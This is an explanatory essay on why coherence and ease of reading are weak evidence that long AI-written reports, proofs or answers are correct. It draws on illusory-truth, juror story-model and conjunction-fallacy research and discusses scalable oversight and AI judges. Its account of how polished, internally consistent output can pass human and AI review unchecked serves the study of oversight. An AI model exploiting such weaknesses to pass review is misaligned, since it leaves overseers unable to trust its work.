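# Coherence as a misleading cue in judging long AI-written work

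## What a reviewer of a long AI-written document has to judge

A text is coherent when its parts fit together without contradictions or gaps. People reviewing a long report, proof or answer decide whether to believe it partly by how coherent it is and how easily it reads. Language models can now write long documents that read well whether or not the content is right. People and AI models rate these documents, often by doing little more than reading them.

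Suppose a bicycle retailer asks an AI system for a 30-page report on the German market for electric cargo bikes, where the trade association puts annual sales at 60,000, and gets three versions. The first has missing verbs and unfinished sentences, but its figures are right. The second is well written but gives annual sales as 60,000 on page 4 and 160,000 on page 22. The third reads smoothly and uses 160,000 throughout, and its growth rate, revenue forecast and advice to open twelve shops all follow from that number with no arithmetic errors.

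The retailer will notice the bad grammar on page 1 and, with some attention, the conflicting figures by page 22. The third version contains no sign of its error, so a reader can find it only by checking the association's statistics or by knowing the trade well enough to doubt the number.

Broken grammar lowers *fluency*, which is how easily a reader can process a text. The two sales figures damage coherence. The third version is fluent and coherent but lacks *correctness*, which requires true claims and valid reasoning. A reader can judge fluency and coherence from the page alone, but judging correctness usually also takes a source, a measurement, a repeated calculation or the reader's own expertise. The retailer also doesn't see the searches that the system ran, the web pages it opened or the drafts it dropped. It has only a *finished artifact*, which is the completed report, proof, answer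 or program that a reviewer receives without the work that led to it.

Coherence and correctness are hard to separate when judging reasoning, because bad reasoning, unlike a wrong figure, can be visible in the document itself. *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, treats logical quality as separate from both fluency and factual correctness. It defines logical quality as whether the claims fit together, have explicit support and let a reader verify them. A careful reader could in principle catch a circular argument without consulting another source. In practice, *DREAM* (2026), another evaluation of research reports, points out that such flaws often appear in fluent, well-structured text. A mathematical proof is the extreme case, because a complete proof contains everything a competent reader needs to check it. But checking it means redoing each inference, which is much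 slower than reading it.

A contradiction proves that a report contains an error. Sales in one year cannot have been both 60,000 and 160,000, so the retailer knows without consulting anybody that at least one figure is wrong, though not which one. The absence of contradictions doesn't prove that a report is correct, because false statements can agree with each other. In the third version they agree because the system derived all of them from the same bad input. An editor could even turn the second version into the third by noticing the clash, settling on 160,000 and "correcting" page 4. The report would then be more coherent but less correct, and the only visible trace of the error would be gone. The absence of contradictions may still make a report more likely to be true, but how much more depends on how the text was produced.

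### Cue validity

In psychology, a cue is a visible feature from which people infer a hidden one, and *cue validity* is how strongly the cue is associated with the hidden quality. The idea comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgment. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as two halves with the cues between them. One half covers how closely each cue tracks the hidden quality in the world, and the other covers how much weight the judge gives each cue. Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the true values.

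In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Data like these let a researcher test separately whether the inkblot factors carried information about IQ and whether the clinicians used them. The same two questions apply to coherence. A reviewer may rely heavily on it where it tracks correctness only weakly, and the experience of reading will not reveal the mismatch.

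How well a cue predicts quality can also change, as it recently has in scientific writing. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, and estimated from the wording of the abstracts which ones a language model had helped to write. They compared the complexity of the writing, a composite of sentence length and syllables per word, with whether a preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 28,000 referee reports from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The study does not establish cause, its detection method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily,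 and the papers were written before stronger models came out. Still, Kusumegi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that writers no longer need effort or command of a topic to produce elaborate prose.

The weight judges give a cue can change more slowly than the cue's actual relation to quality. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, used 124,615 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2025 to estimate how much weight human reviewers gave to long non-technical words. For comparison, Zheng used AI-generated reviews of the same papers, all produced in early 2025 by one model family with one prompt so that the AI reviewer's standard could not change from year to year.

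Early in the period, an abstract one standard deviation higher in such words received a score about 0.14 standard deviations higher from human reviewers, other text features being equal. By the end, the difference was -0.015, practically zero. For the AI rater, it hardly changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. The human reviewers had apparently learned to discount the cue, while the AI rater kept giving higher scores for it. One weakness is that Zheng measured only the wording of abstracts, while the AI rater had read whole papers.

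In both studies, a feature of the text lost its link to expert approval once machines could produce it easily. The same may be true of coherence, though neither study examined it. Nor did they measure fluency, since long words make a text harder to read. Both studies also judged quality by reviewers' verdicts, which do not establish that the work is correct.

### Who judges AI output, and why

Buyers and editors, the most familiar judges, have to decide whether to pay for a document, publish it or act on it. In 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report that it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for $290,000. The report contained references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University,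 noticed the problem when the report credited a law professor at the same university with a book outside the professor's field. Rudge had never heard of the book, but a reader who did not know the professor's work would have seen an ordinary citation.

Deloitte removed the false references, disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and agreed to a partial refund. It maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood, and it may be right. But if the argument reads just as smoothly without the invented sources, then its smoothness was not evidence that the sources existed.

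KPMG, another consulting firm, published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and later withdrew it. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all disputed what it said about their use of AI. These organisations could check the claims more easily than most readers could. South Africa also withdrew its national policy on AI when it emerged that at least six of the document's 67 academic references were fabricated. In these cases, readers found the errors mostly by knowing or looking up something that was not in the document. The cases don't show how common such errors are, because a false claim that nobody checks never reaches the news.

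Some judges never use the documents. Developers employ these raters to compare a model's answers, and use the ratings to improve the next version. This is *preference training*, which means training a model to produce outputs that judges rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A rater who overrates a smooth report adds to the reward for smoothness in general, while a buyer who does so makes only one bad purchase.

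This kind of training affects writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models continue the same human-written openings. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that developers had trained further to be a helpful assistant. An AI-writing detector flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Anand and colleagues describe the recognisable style as polished, hedged and highly regular in structure. The further training includes worked examples as well as ratings, so ratings may not explain the whole difference, and a detector does not measure ease of reading. But an assistant's polish evidently comes in large part from this further training, and it will be there whether or not a given report is sound.

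AI models also do much of the judging, mainly because of cost. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores the answers in a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that training and testing a model takes so many evaluations that relying on human experts alone would be too expensive. They gathered research reports from 19 families of AI systems, and most of the reports were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the cargo-bike report would be among the longest in the collection.

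Some benchmarks score the qualities a reader can judge from the document alone separately from the accuracy of its claims. In *DEER* (2025), an AI judge uses a list of criteria and expert guidance to score a report on structural coherence, style and soundness of analysis, among other things. A separate program extracts the factual claims and compares those it can verify with the sources the report cites. Both steps together cost about $0.50 to $1.00 per report. The claim check would catch the error in the third cargo-bike report if that report cited the association's statistics and misstated them. But if the report took the 160,000 figure from a careless blog post and cited the post accurately, the claim would pass.

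Researchers have recently had to start judging AI-written work too, because AI now produces research as well as reports about it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and within a day it had withdrawn three of them for errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That is about 0.4%, but it reflects only the errors found in a day. It is little evidence about the other 719, which readers need time to check.

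Reviewers inside AI companies are short of time too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, a reviewer who knows enough to check a document may still judge it by how it reads, because there isn't time to check it.

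### Judging work by a more capable system

Lack of knowledge is the harder problem, and a field called *scalable oversight* looks for methods that let a weaker judge reliably evaluate the work of a more capable AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual framing as a trusted but weaker judge, either a person or a model, trying to get useful work out of a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust yet. Some proposed methods have AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge, and others break a hard question into parts the judge can handle.

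Recchia and colleagues also point out that people most want AI help where human expertise is scarce or unreliable, yet they need that same expertise to judge whether the help is any good. The retailer can get around this problem because the association publishes its statistics, which take ten minutes to look up. For a long proof in a narrow field, or a safety analysis of a new AI model, there may be no published source to check and few people who could say whether the work is right.

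In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge's verdict is used in training, where the aim is a reliable reward signal even though human supervision is scarce or less capable than the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with models already in use, where the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person is in much the same position as the retailer, with a finished piece of work and perhaps no quick way to look anything up.

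How strong is a finished document's coherence as evidence that it is correct? If it is weak evidence, what should oversight rely on instead?

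## How ease of reading raises judged truth

People are more likely to believe a statement when they can process it easily. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency* and have studied its effect on belief since the 1970s, mostly by showing participants short trivia statements twice, because people process a sentence more easily the second time.

### From an easy sentence to a believed one

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, describes how ease of processing leads to belief. Clear print, simple wording, knowledge of the topic and having seen a statement before all make it easier to process. Coherence helps too, because material whose parts agree takes less effort to follow than material that contradicts itself. Readers feel the ease but have little sense of where it comes from. For example, people who read instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected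 the exercise to be harder.

People interpret the feeling of ease according to the question they are trying to answer. If they are asked whether they have seen a word before, they take ease as a sign that they have. If they are asked how long the word stayed on the screen, they take ease as a sign that it stayed longer. If they are asked whether a claim is true, they count ease in the claim's favour.

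According to Schwarz, people judge a claim by whether it fits what they know, is consistent, is supported by evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. A claim that passes these checks is often easy to process, so people can save effort by relying on that ease instead of making the slower checks. This misleads them when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the font.

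The classic experiment, which predates this explanation, is reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). It had people rate the truth of 60 statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The statements covered politics, sport, the arts and other fields, and they sounded plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives the false example that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Some statements were repeated in later sessions. Ratings rose for these statements, whether true or false, and stayed the same for the rest. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

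Repetition makes a claim easier to read, but someone who sees it again may also vaguely remember it and suppose that it came from a reliable source. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, therefore varied ease of reading without repeating anything. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which did not. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

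The colour effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) give it as *d* = 0.13, meaning the two averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations. The effect of repetition is usually several times as large. But nobody has matched the colours and the repetitions for how much ease they produce, as a referee points out in the *Peer Review File* of a recent meta-analysis, so this difference doesn't show that ease of seeing matters less than ease of understanding.

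People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. Silva and colleagues trained participants to associate this ease, or fluency, with falseness. Participants found the association harder to learn when fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast, and those who learned it with colour did not apply it to repeated statements. The ICLR reviewers who stopped rewarding long words may have learned in a similar way, through reviewing. If so, they might still trust a text that is easy to read for some other reason.

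### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. They estimate the effect of repetition at *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Like *d*, *g* measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, but it is adjusted for small samples.

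In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people at intervals from a few minutes to a month. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and the gap shrank as the delay grew. In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, 70 participants called 61% of repeated statements true, compared with 51% of new ones, which suggests that repetition changes some judgments but leaves most as they would have been.

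Ye and colleagues report in their supplement that the estimate was 0.57 before correction. They lowered it because the smaller, less precise studies reported larger effects, which happens when researchers leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished. To correct the estimate, they fitted a curve relating each study's result to its imprecision, then took the value the curve predicts for a perfectly precise study.

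The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues in 2010, covered 51 studies. It put the effect at 0.39 for ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and at about 0.50 for repeated statements compared with new ones. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) point out in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that the meta-analysis did not formally test for publication bias. Without its correction for this bias, the 2026 estimate would be higher than the 2010 one, so its lower figure does not mean that the effect has faded in newer experiments.

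Both meta-analyses had to fill gaps in the data. Henderson, Westwood and Simons had planned their own meta-analysis but gave up because too many papers left out the necessary statistics. Ye and colleagues estimated the missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes. When they tried the lowest and highest values seen in other studies, the overall result ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. The effect's existence is hard to doubt, but its estimated size is not precise to two decimal places.

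Results also vary widely between experiments, which the average does not show. The estimates below come from Ye and colleagues, and the last column gives the number of results each estimate is based on.

| Condition | *g* | Results |
|---|---|---|
| At first showing, participants judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 | 78 |
| At first showing, they do an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
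| At first showing, they only read or listen | 0.47 | 73 |
| Something indicates that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Nothing indicates whether it is true | 0.43 | 287 |
| Something indicates that it is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| A warning before the final rating that some statements are false | 0.38 | 66 |
| No such warning | 0.37 | 41 |

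The effect nearly disappears when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. Ye and colleagues think the question prompts people to search their knowledge, so they rely less on ease. This protection faded after about two days in the individual studies that tested it. A general warning made no reliable difference, but information that a particular statement was false could reverse the effect, so that people believed it less than a new one. Telling people the answer afterwards worked well, while attaching a "false" label did not reliably help, although only five results concern such labels.

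The estimate did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33).

### Whether knowledge protects people

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. A test after the experiment confirmed that participants had this knowledge. The finding challenged a long-held assumption that people rely on ease only when they don't know the answer.

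Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people answer. Suppose that a person retrieves the relevant fact with probability *K*, relies on ease with probability *F*, and when guessing says "true" with probability *G*. The models differ in whether knowledge or ease comes first. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is:

- Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]
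- Ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Repetition raises *F*, the chance that people rely on ease of reading to judge a claim. For a well-known falsehood, the chance that they retrieve the relevant knowledge (*K*) might be 0.9, and the chance that they guess "true" when they use neither knowledge nor ease (*G*) might be 0.5. If repetition raises *F* from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of people who accept the falsehood rises from 6% to 6.5% when people use knowledge first, and from 24% to 33.5% when they use ease first. The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, and Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes neglect knowledge they have.

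Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer dispute this in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They argue that the knowledge-first model was at a disadvantage for two reasons. *F* and *G* appear only in one combination in its formula, so no data could separate them. The model also assumed that people recognise a falsehood as readily as a truth, which is doubtful because a false sentence is less likely than a true one to remind them of the relevant fact. After both features were changed, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets. Much of the older material was also a weak test, because the 2015 norms counted a falsehood as known if 60% of a comparison group had answered correctly.

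Shechter and Klauer's first experiment included falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Among 198 participants, repetition raised judged truth by *d* = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results, but the ease-first model did not. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. Helpful hints, such as the fact that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, made the students much more accurate but did not change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though both models fitted poorly by the usual statistical test.

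Firm knowledge therefore seems to weaken the effect, and the 2015 paper's title is too strong. But repetition made even absurd claims seem slightly more true. The dispute matters least for readers who know nothing about the subject, for whom *K* is zero. Both formulas then reduce to *F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*, so both models predict that these readers will rely on ease of reading. A retailer who has never looked up cargo bike sales is in that position with the figure of 160,000.

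### Ease or a network of associations

Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a different explanation in 2017, the *referential theory*, in which people judge a statement by how many associations it activates in memory and how well these fit together. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, illustrate it with the statement that Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", was a German fighter pilot in the First World War. Reading the statement activates ideas such as "Red Baron" and "World War I" and the links between them, or creates those links if they are new. On a second reading, more of the links are in place, so the statement is easier to process and seems truer. According to the theory, the ease is a by-product of the links and does not cause the belief.

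In this theory, the coherence of a reader's associations directly affects belief. Ye and colleagues explain that repeating the same names and concepts should not raise belief if the statements connect them in conflicting ways. But a document can itself supply coherent associations. In the retailer's third report, the forecast and the advice both link back to the false figure of 160,000. If the theory extends to long texts, a reader who finishes that report has many consistent associations with that figure. In the second report, the figures of 60,000 and 160,000 would create conflicting associations.

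Time pressure can help compare the explanations, because hurried people should rely more on ease if it is a shortcut that competes with a slower search of memory. In the Mannheim experiment, 36 participants had only 650 milliseconds to answer after the response options appeared, and the other 34 had no time limit. Repetition had the same effect in both groups. This fits the referential theory, in which hurried and careful judgments come from the same associations. But the evidence is weak, because the statements were so obscure that people with extra time had little knowledge to search.

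Colour contrast supports the other explanation, because printing "Osorno is in Chile" in blue adds no associations to it. Ye and colleagues treat the two explanations as compatible, and recent work on response times also suggests that several influences are involved. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), people read repeated questions faster and were biased towards answering "true". They may also have gathered evidence for that answer faster, but the evidence for this appeared only when the analysis included reading time.

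### When ease is a reasonable cue

The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that trusting statements that are easy to process is justified if most of the statements a person encounters are true. Earlier encounters make a statement easier to process, so ease partly reflects what the person has encountered before.

Suppose there are 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements about the bicycle trade, and the retailer has come across 300 of the true ones and 100 of the false ones. Of the 400 statements that now feel familiar, 75% are true, compared with 50% of all the statements. If the retailer had come across 100 of each kind, familiar statements would be no more likely to be true than unfamiliar ones. The defence of relying on familiarity therefore depends on where the statements come from, and it weakens when somebody can produce false ones as easily as true ones.

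In experiments, ease of reading is usually no guide to truth, because the experimenter chooses which statements to repeat without regard to whether they are true, but participants rely on it anyway. Ye and colleagues found that the share of true statements in an experiment made no difference to how much repetition raised judged truth. Participants apparently bring the habit with them and don't adjust it to the statements they are shown.

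A second possible reason to trust ease is that true statements may be easier to process than false ones. Five experiments with 712 participants in total tested this. People found true statements easier to read and true calculations easier to read or hear. But a larger repeat of the first experiment showed that this held only for statements whose truth they already knew. When they didn't know, true and false statements were equally easy. Ease depended on what people believed, so it matched truth only as far as their beliefs were correct. It is therefore little help to someone reading outside their own field.

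People do much better with news. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12), and 298 of the 303 results pointed in that direction. They also erred towards scepticism, as they were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (*d* = 0.32).

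These results are consistent with the research on repetition because the studies used different materials. False news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news, and readers can notice that. Fact-checkers had also already singled out the false items that Pfänder and Altay used. Researchers who study repetition, by contrast, pick statements that give readers no clues about whether they are true. At Mannheim, the false statements happened to sound better than the true ones, and participants accepted 61% of the false statements and 52% of the true ones.

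People can therefore tell true from false fairly well when false material looks different from true material. A wrong sales figure in a polished report is more like the Mannheim trivia than like a sensational headline, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong.

### From single statements to long documents

Nearly all the research on repetition and ease of reading uses single short statements. Henderson, Westwood and Simons catalogued 181 studies of the illusory truth effect, and most of them repeated trivia word for word within one session. Applying these results to a 30-page report is an inference, and there are reasons to expect the effect to be stronger there and reasons to expect it to be weaker.

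Long reports repeat claims, usually in different words. The same figure may appear in the summary, the analysis and the recommendations. Rewording a claim may not weaken the effect of repetition on belief. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, restating the gist of a statement raised belief at least as much as repeating it exactly, although only 16 results concern restatements.

A reviewer, however, reads in order to judge, which nearly removed the effect of repetition in the experiments on single statements. But reviewers may not keep asking whether each sentence is true for 30 pages. Schwarz also notes that people respond more to changes in ease than to a steady level, so a report that is clear throughout might benefit less from its clarity than a single clear sentence among unclear ones. Ye and colleagues' figures tentatively support this. The effect was 0.38 when the same people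 saw both repeated and new statements and 0.17 when different groups saw each, but the second estimate rests on five results and could easily be zero.

An organisation cannot use the standard experiments to choose reviewers who are less susceptible to ease of reading. When Calio and colleagues tested the same people about a week apart, a person's score in one session barely predicted their score in the next, probably because the measure is too unreliable for individuals.

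The largest gap in these experiments is coherence. A sentence about Osorno has no parts that could support or contradict each other, so we learn much more from them about fluency than about the effect of a long, coherent argument.

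## How a connected account raises confidence

Jurors have to judge a whole body of evidence rather than a single statement. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie began studying how they do it, mostly with mock jurors, volunteers who reach a verdict on a shortened version of a trial. Mock jurors are somewhat like the retailer, because they have a lot of connected material and no independent way to find out what happened.

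### The story model

Evidence at a trial arrives over several days, out of order and with gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on others. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) propose a *story model*, in which jurors cope by turning the evidence into a causal story of what happened. They then base the verdict on the story and not on the evidence itself.

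The juror builds the story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a complete story contains, such as people's goals, actions and the consequences. The judge tells the juror which verdicts are possible and what each one requires, and the juror picks the verdict that fits the story best.

A juror may build several stories but usually accepts the most coherent one. Pennington and Hastie count a story as coherent if it has all its parts (completeness), has no contradictions (consistency) and resembles events that the juror knows of or can imagine (plausibility). The retailer knows little about cargo bike sales and so has almost nothing to test a report's plausibility against. That leaves completeness and consistency, and the third report has both.

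A juror's confidence in the verdict depends on how coherent the story is, how well it fits the verdict, and its *uniqueness*, meaning whether it is the only coherent story. If a second story is also coherent, the juror should become less sure of the first.

### The same evidence in a different order

Pennington and Hastie's early interviews showed that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence. In a later memory test, mock jurors were more likely to say they recognised sentences from the story behind their verdict, including sentences they had never heard. But a juror could decide first and then build a story to justify the decision, so neither result shows that stories cause verdicts.

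Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easy each side's story was to build. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Each side's sentences followed either the order of the events (story order) or the order of the witnesses' testimony (witness order). The table gives the share of students who chose "guilty".

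| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same 100 sentences, but the conviction rate differed by 47 percentage points between the two extremes. It was about 60% when both sides used the same kind of order, so a side benefited from being easier to follow than its opponent. An AI system writing a report does something similar to putting evidence in story order when it collects facts from scattered web pages and arranges them into a connected account. This makes the facts easier to follow but no more reliable.

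Whatever their verdict, students were most confident when both sides' evidence came in story order. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and they took it as a further sign that the strength of the rival story matters. But if uniqueness works as the model describes, two clear stories should have left students less sure. Perhaps a case that is easy to follow makes people more confident in whatever they conclude, as research on processing fluency would suggest. Students' ratings of the strength of each side's case fit the model better, because they depended partly on the order of the other side's evidence.

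A rival story may also need to be good to make any difference. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports conviction rates of 42% to 45% when the defence offered no story and 48% to 54% when it offered a weak one. The difference was not statistically reliable, so Hastie's conclusion that a weak story is worse than none is too strong, but the weak story clearly didn't help. Hastie also describes another unpublished study, in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% after one that previewed the defence's. A report's executive summary gives readers a similar preview.

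### One judgment at the end or many along the way

In 1992 Pennington and Hastie published three more experiments. The first again varied how easy the stories were to build. This changed the verdicts and how strongly information about credibility influenced them. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so differences in memory do not explain the change in verdicts.

The other two experiments varied when people gave their judgments. Those who judged once, at the end of the case, behaved as the story model predicts. Those who judged after each block of evidence simply kept a running estimate and moved it up or down with each block. The completeness of the story had more effect in the conditions that made people more likely to build a story.

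Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), compared the two ways of judging with a case that had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Of 159 participants, about half gave a judgment after every piece and the rest only after each set of four. All of them also estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. From these answers, Qiao and Lagnado used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have concluded. For example, someone who thinks guilt is 50% likely, and then hears evidence that they consider 80% likely if the defendant is guilty and 40% likely if not, should move to 67%:

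(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

People who judged piece by piece stayed close to these calculated values. People who judged whole sets also stayed close when the prosecution's evidence came last, but when the defence's came last they put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their own answers implied 63%. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge everything at once may forget or play down evidence that doesn't fit their story. They also point out that it is hard to estimate the combined likelihood of four pieces of evidence, so the calculated value may be unreliable.

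People who judged piece by piece were affected by the order of the evidence, though. Their final estimate of guilt was 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did, while order made no reliable difference to people who judged whole sets. Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order as long as each piece of evidence keeps the same strength, so participants probably rated the same evidence differently depending on when they saw it. Oversight methods that break a long piece of work into parts could have the same problem. They may stop a good story from hiding a weak part, but the judge may then give too much weight to the last parts.

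### Weak sources and long chains of inference

In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* (1993), Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors are swayed too much by a story's consistency and plausibility. They also conclude that jurors give too little weight to how credible the sources are and how strongly each inference follows from the one before. They present these conclusions as a consequence of their model and do not measure how large the error is. They recommend that judges give jurors explicit guidance on assessing both sources and inferences.

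Both weaknesses matter for a report like the retailer's. If its sales figure came from a careless blog post, its advice is no more reliable than the post, however well the advice follows from the figure. Long chains of inference are also less reliable than short ones, even when every source is good. If a recommendation depends on five steps, and each is 90% likely to hold given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. A reader who finds every step reasonable may well be more confident in the recommendation than that.

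### Consistent evidence and the illusion of validity

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that consistency can raise confidence while accuracy falls. People predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C, but in the standard statistical model of prediction, the two predictions are equally accurate on average.

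In their experiment, people predicted students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. Kahneman and Tversky told them that all the tests were equally good predictors, but that the two tests in one pair were highly correlated with each other and the two in the other pair were not. Correlated tests usually give similar scores, so they look consistent. But the second test then adds little, because it mostly repeats the first. If each test has a correlation of *r* with grades, and the tests have a correlation of *c* with each other, the best prediction from both has a correlation with grades of

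*r* × √(2 / (1 + *c*))

If *r* is 0.4, two unrelated tests together reach 0.57, while two tests with a correlation of 0.8 reach only 0.42, hardly better than one test alone. Yet the participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, across the whole range of predicted grades.

Kahneman and Tversky call this unwarranted confidence the *illusion of validity*. They note that it often persists in people who know about it, such as interviewers who feel sure about a candidate although they know interviews predict performance poorly. The third cargo-bike report could have the same effect. Everything in it follows from one number, so there is only one reason to believe it, but the retailer may feel that there are several.

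### Added detail and the conjunction fallacy

Detail can also make an account more convincing while making it less likely to be true. Two things can't be more probable together than either is alone, because whenever both are true, each is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect this rule. They described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, but 85% chose it, a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*.

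The added detail can be a cause or a motive. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank, by likelihood, possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. When it said he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman remark that a lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although every guess lowers the probability that the whole account is true. If the cargo-bike report added that city subsidies had caused the jump in sales, the figure of 160,000 might seem more believable for the same reason.

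The main objection is that people may not be answering the question the experimenters meant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible", as in "a credible story". Readers assume that the description of Linda is relevant, which it would not be if the question were purely mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students, 15 of whom broke the rule, and asked them to explain "probability" to an imagined person who did not know the word. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

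The wording of the question matters. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of students estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. The figure fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group. But misreading one word does not fully explain the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also had 125 students bet real money on sequences of die rolls, without mentioning probability, and 65% chose a sequence that was necessarily less likely than another on offer. In 2021, Wong, Cheng, Feldman and their co-authors repeated the Linda problem with varied wording and 1,032 participants. They found the effect again, and found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes it. The effect did not appear with a second description, of a man called James.

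Even if the objection is correct, it leaves a problem for judging reports. If reviewers interpret "Is this probably right?" as "Is this a credible story?", they may be reasoning sensibly, but the organisation that asked will get their opinion of the story's credibility instead of the report's accuracy.

### Reinterpreting the evidence

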